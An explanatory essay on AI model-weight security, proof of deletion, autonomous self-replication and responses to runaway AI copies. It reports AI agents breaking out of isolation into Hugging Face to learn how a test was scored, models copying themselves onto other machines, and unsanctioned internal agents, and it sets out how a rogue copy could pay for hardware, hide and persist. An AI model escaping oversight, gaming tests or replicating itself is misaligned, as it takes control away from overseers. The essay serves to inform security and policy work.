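An AI company can't keep its models' weights locked away, because its chips have to read them to answer every request. OpenAI explains that a company must decrypt the weights and keep them available online to use them, and that researchers need access to them as well. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, though the speaker expects weights to be increasingly confined to data centres.

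A company that serves millions of customers runs many copies of its AI system at once, often in buildings that belong to another company. It has to protect every copy, because a thief needs only one. Stealing the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The file's size helps the defenders a little, because a terabyte takes time to send and a company can limit how much data leaves its data centres.

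People with permission to use the weights can also pass them on, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 3* reports that users posted its weights on several websites within a week of its limited release to researchers.

Knowledge of how to train a model is even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, points out that someone can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation. But a rival who learns a method, unlike one who steals the weights, still has to train a model.

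### RAND's five levels

The first widely used scale for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attack that each should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
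| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for it. Even a data centre that met them would only "plausibly" stop a top-priority attack by a national security agency.

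The levels also depend on what attackers can do with a given budget, and AI is changing that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A gang with such a model might be able to carry out an attack that once required a state agency. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives this as one reason for a national effort to reach the top level. Defenders can use such models too, but a company that leaves its protection unchanged will probably drop to a lower level.

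### What the companies say

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3, a stricter security standard that covers attacks by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. The company rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the SL4 security level became a recommendation for the whole industry, and that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. It kept its existing protections and said in April that it had launched its planned research projects, some of them on information security.

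In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi objects that Anthropic should at least be trying hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do. The objection seems fair, because if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, a company with less protection is taking the risk that its own policy describes. Anthropic's argument is a better reason for a law than for any one company to wait.

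In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding encryption and other protection for the weights of its more capable models, including Astra, which it had not yet released. It did not say which of RAND's security levels this would reach. Companies have good reason to be vague, since details of their defences would help attackers, but this vagueness leaves outsiders with little more than the companies' word.

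The leading companies can probably keep their model weights from most criminals. They probably can't keep them from a determined major state, and Hendrycks and colleagues assume the same. Such a theft would end a company's exclusive possession of the model but wouldn't make it public, because the state would have its own reasons to keep the weights secret. It would then have to guard them against the same kinds of attack.

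### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If the United States and China agreed to destroy a dangerous model, inspectors could watch a company erase the file, but they wouldn't learn whether copies existed elsewhere. Missile cuts are easier to verify because inspectors can watch the missiles being cut up and count the ones that remain.

Training adds to the problem because developers save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the late ones may be nearly as good as the finished one. Tamper-proof records of the whole training run would help, but Barnett doubts they would be enough. The developer has the hardware in its own building, so it could secretly keep a copy more easily than any outsider could steal one.

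Barnett therefore thinks that a government should start monitoring a developer as soon as the developer has trained such a model, even if it promises never to use the model. The monitors would look for signs that someone was running the model or moving its weights. But there might already be a copy elsewhere by the time they arrived. If the developer had shared the weights with a few partners, officials might stop those partners from passing them on, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that they hadn't already done so.

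Inspectors could check chips instead of looking for files. This would be a reasonable substitute for proof of deletion if the model needed a large data centre, but a poor one if it ran on eight chips.

### What a system would need to survive by itself

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Researchers often pair it with adaptation, the ability to deal with new obstacles, including people's attempts to shut the system down.

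To copy itself, a closed model would first have to get past the defences meant to stop thieves, because it doesn't normally have access to its own weights. Each copy would then need hardware to run on. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together cost roughly $17,000 a month to rent at the price SemiAnalysis gives. The system would have to earn that money, steal it, or use hardware without paying.

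A system that copied itself would also need upkeep, because servers break down and hosting companies close accounts. It would have to hide what it was from the hardware's owner, its developer and the police, any of whom might be able to switch it off.

### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the separate skills a system would need to copy itself, mostly using simulated versions of outside services. The institute treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that lacks these skills probably can't copy itself, while one that has them all might still fail to combine them in the real world.

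In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models did well on the early stages of replication but badly on later ones, such as keeping copies running. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The law firm CMS adds in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts a model as self-replicating only if its copies can persist and work on different kinds of computer, and it also reports significant obstacles.

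Newer models are better at copying models onto other machines. In an experiment published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy on another machine in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for an older model. The main reason for calm, according to Live in the Future, is that the target machines were deliberately made easy to break into, while real organisations protect machines with expensive chips more carefully than almost anything else they own.

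METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at the different danger of agents running inside an AI company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Such agents wouldn't have to move the weights out of the company or pay for chips. METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small operation of this kind but could not have made it hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

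METR's access was unusually good, but the companies could remove information they didn't want published, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. The findings also describe models from before the summer of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what Astra or Fable 5.2 could do.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scored, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The break-in shows that the models could get past controls meant to isolate them, but it does not show that they could support themselves outside the company.

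### Few and poor, or able to persist?

One view is that runaway copies would remain a minor threat, because every AI chip belongs to someone who pays for its electricity and wants to use it. Copies that took over other people's machines would keep losing them, and home computers scattered over the internet are poorly suited to running a large model. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) notes that a rogue system might have to piece together computing power from many devices, while the people hunting it could use whole data centres.

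Competition would also keep the copies poor. A company that rents out the same model openly has lower costs because it doesn't have to hide. Once many companies sell human-level work, the price of that work should fall towards the cost of the chips, and a copy that also had to pay for hiding would struggle to pay the rent on its chips.

The opposite view is that a system needs little money to survive. If eight chips can run 50 artificial workers, as in the earlier illustration, each worker has to earn only about $350 a month. A system that does skilled work could easily earn that if customers paid anything close to human wages. It might also find human partners, such as criminals who want a share of the income or a government that considers the system useful. It would then not need to hide from the owner of the hardware.

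Ordinary malicious software has survived for years on other people's machines. Conficker, which began spreading in 2008, infected millions of computers, and security companies were still finding it more than ten years later, despite an international effort to remove it. But Conficker was tiny and could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a human-level system would for now need hardware whose owner is much more likely to notice it.

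A simple calculation borrowed from the study of epidemics shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *f* be the number of new copies that each copy sets up in a month, and *L* the average number of months before somebody shuts a copy down. Each copy then leaves

*R* = *f* × *L*

successors. If a copy founds a new one every two months and lasts one month, *R* is 0.5, and 1,000 copies dwindle to about one after ten generations. If the copies last three months, *R* is 1.5, and 1,000 copies become about 58,000.

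At eight chips each, those 58,000 copies would need more than 460,000 chips. So many owners would notice missing hardware or become suspicious of a customer that *L* would probably fall long before the population grew that large. A small population could escape this limit, especially with human help. A few copies persisting somewhere therefore seems more likely than copies taking over much of the world's hardware, unless they were much better at hiding than people were at finding them. The risk that copies could earn enough to support themselves is greatest soon after the first human-level systems appear, when few others sell the same work and prices are still high.

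A few copies would not always be a serious problem. Barnett points out that some systems might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

### Last resorts

If a runaway copy were found on a rented server, the hosting company could switch the server off. AI companies are also building ways to stop their own systems quickly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade such measures. A company's switch is also of little use against a copy running on someone else's machine.

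Vermeer considers a much worse case, in which a hostile system has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The study examines three responses that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone:

| Response | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Severe damage to power grids and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Highly uncertain, since buildings shield the equipment inside |
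| Shut down the internet | Severe disruption of essential services | Could slow the system's spread, but would not remove it |
| Release specialised AI programs to compete with the system for computing power or delete it | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of these programs too | Speculative, though relatively more promising |

Vermeer estimates that a strong electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. This would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The attack would also make sense only if it hurt the system more than it hurt the people fighting it, who also need electricity and computers.

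Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to complete. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. People would also have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate them.

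Programs that hunt the system would have the advantage of large data centres. However, such a program might need a great deal of independence to win, and people could then lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint responses and concentrate on preventing such a crisis. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they don't have global reach. Vermeer thinks these are probably essential to any response, and they would be far more useful against a system that had reached only a few places. Governments and hosting companies therefore have a strong reason to agree beforehand on who may order a shutdown and how quickly.

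### When anyone can download an equally able model

Most of these precautions lose their purpose once an equally able model is public. Nobody needs to steal a model they can already get, and proving that one company has deleted its copy achieves nothing. The model doesn't have to escape, because a person can train away its safeguards, give it some money and tell it to keep itself running. RAND's levels would protect only models still ahead of the public ones.

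That protection may not last long. Open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Good security can still be valuable during those months, as the early repairs made with Mythos Preview showed. It also keeps a thief from getting the next model before defenders have prepared for it.

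Public models help defenders in some ways. Hospitals and hosting companies can use them to look for intruders. A runaway copy also has less to sell when its customers can run the same model themselves.

But public models make runaway copies harder to recognise. A hosting company that found Claude's weights on a stranger's server would know something was wrong. Kimi K3 would probably be there because an ordinary customer was running it, so the company would have to examine what the model was doing to learn whether anybody was in charge of it.
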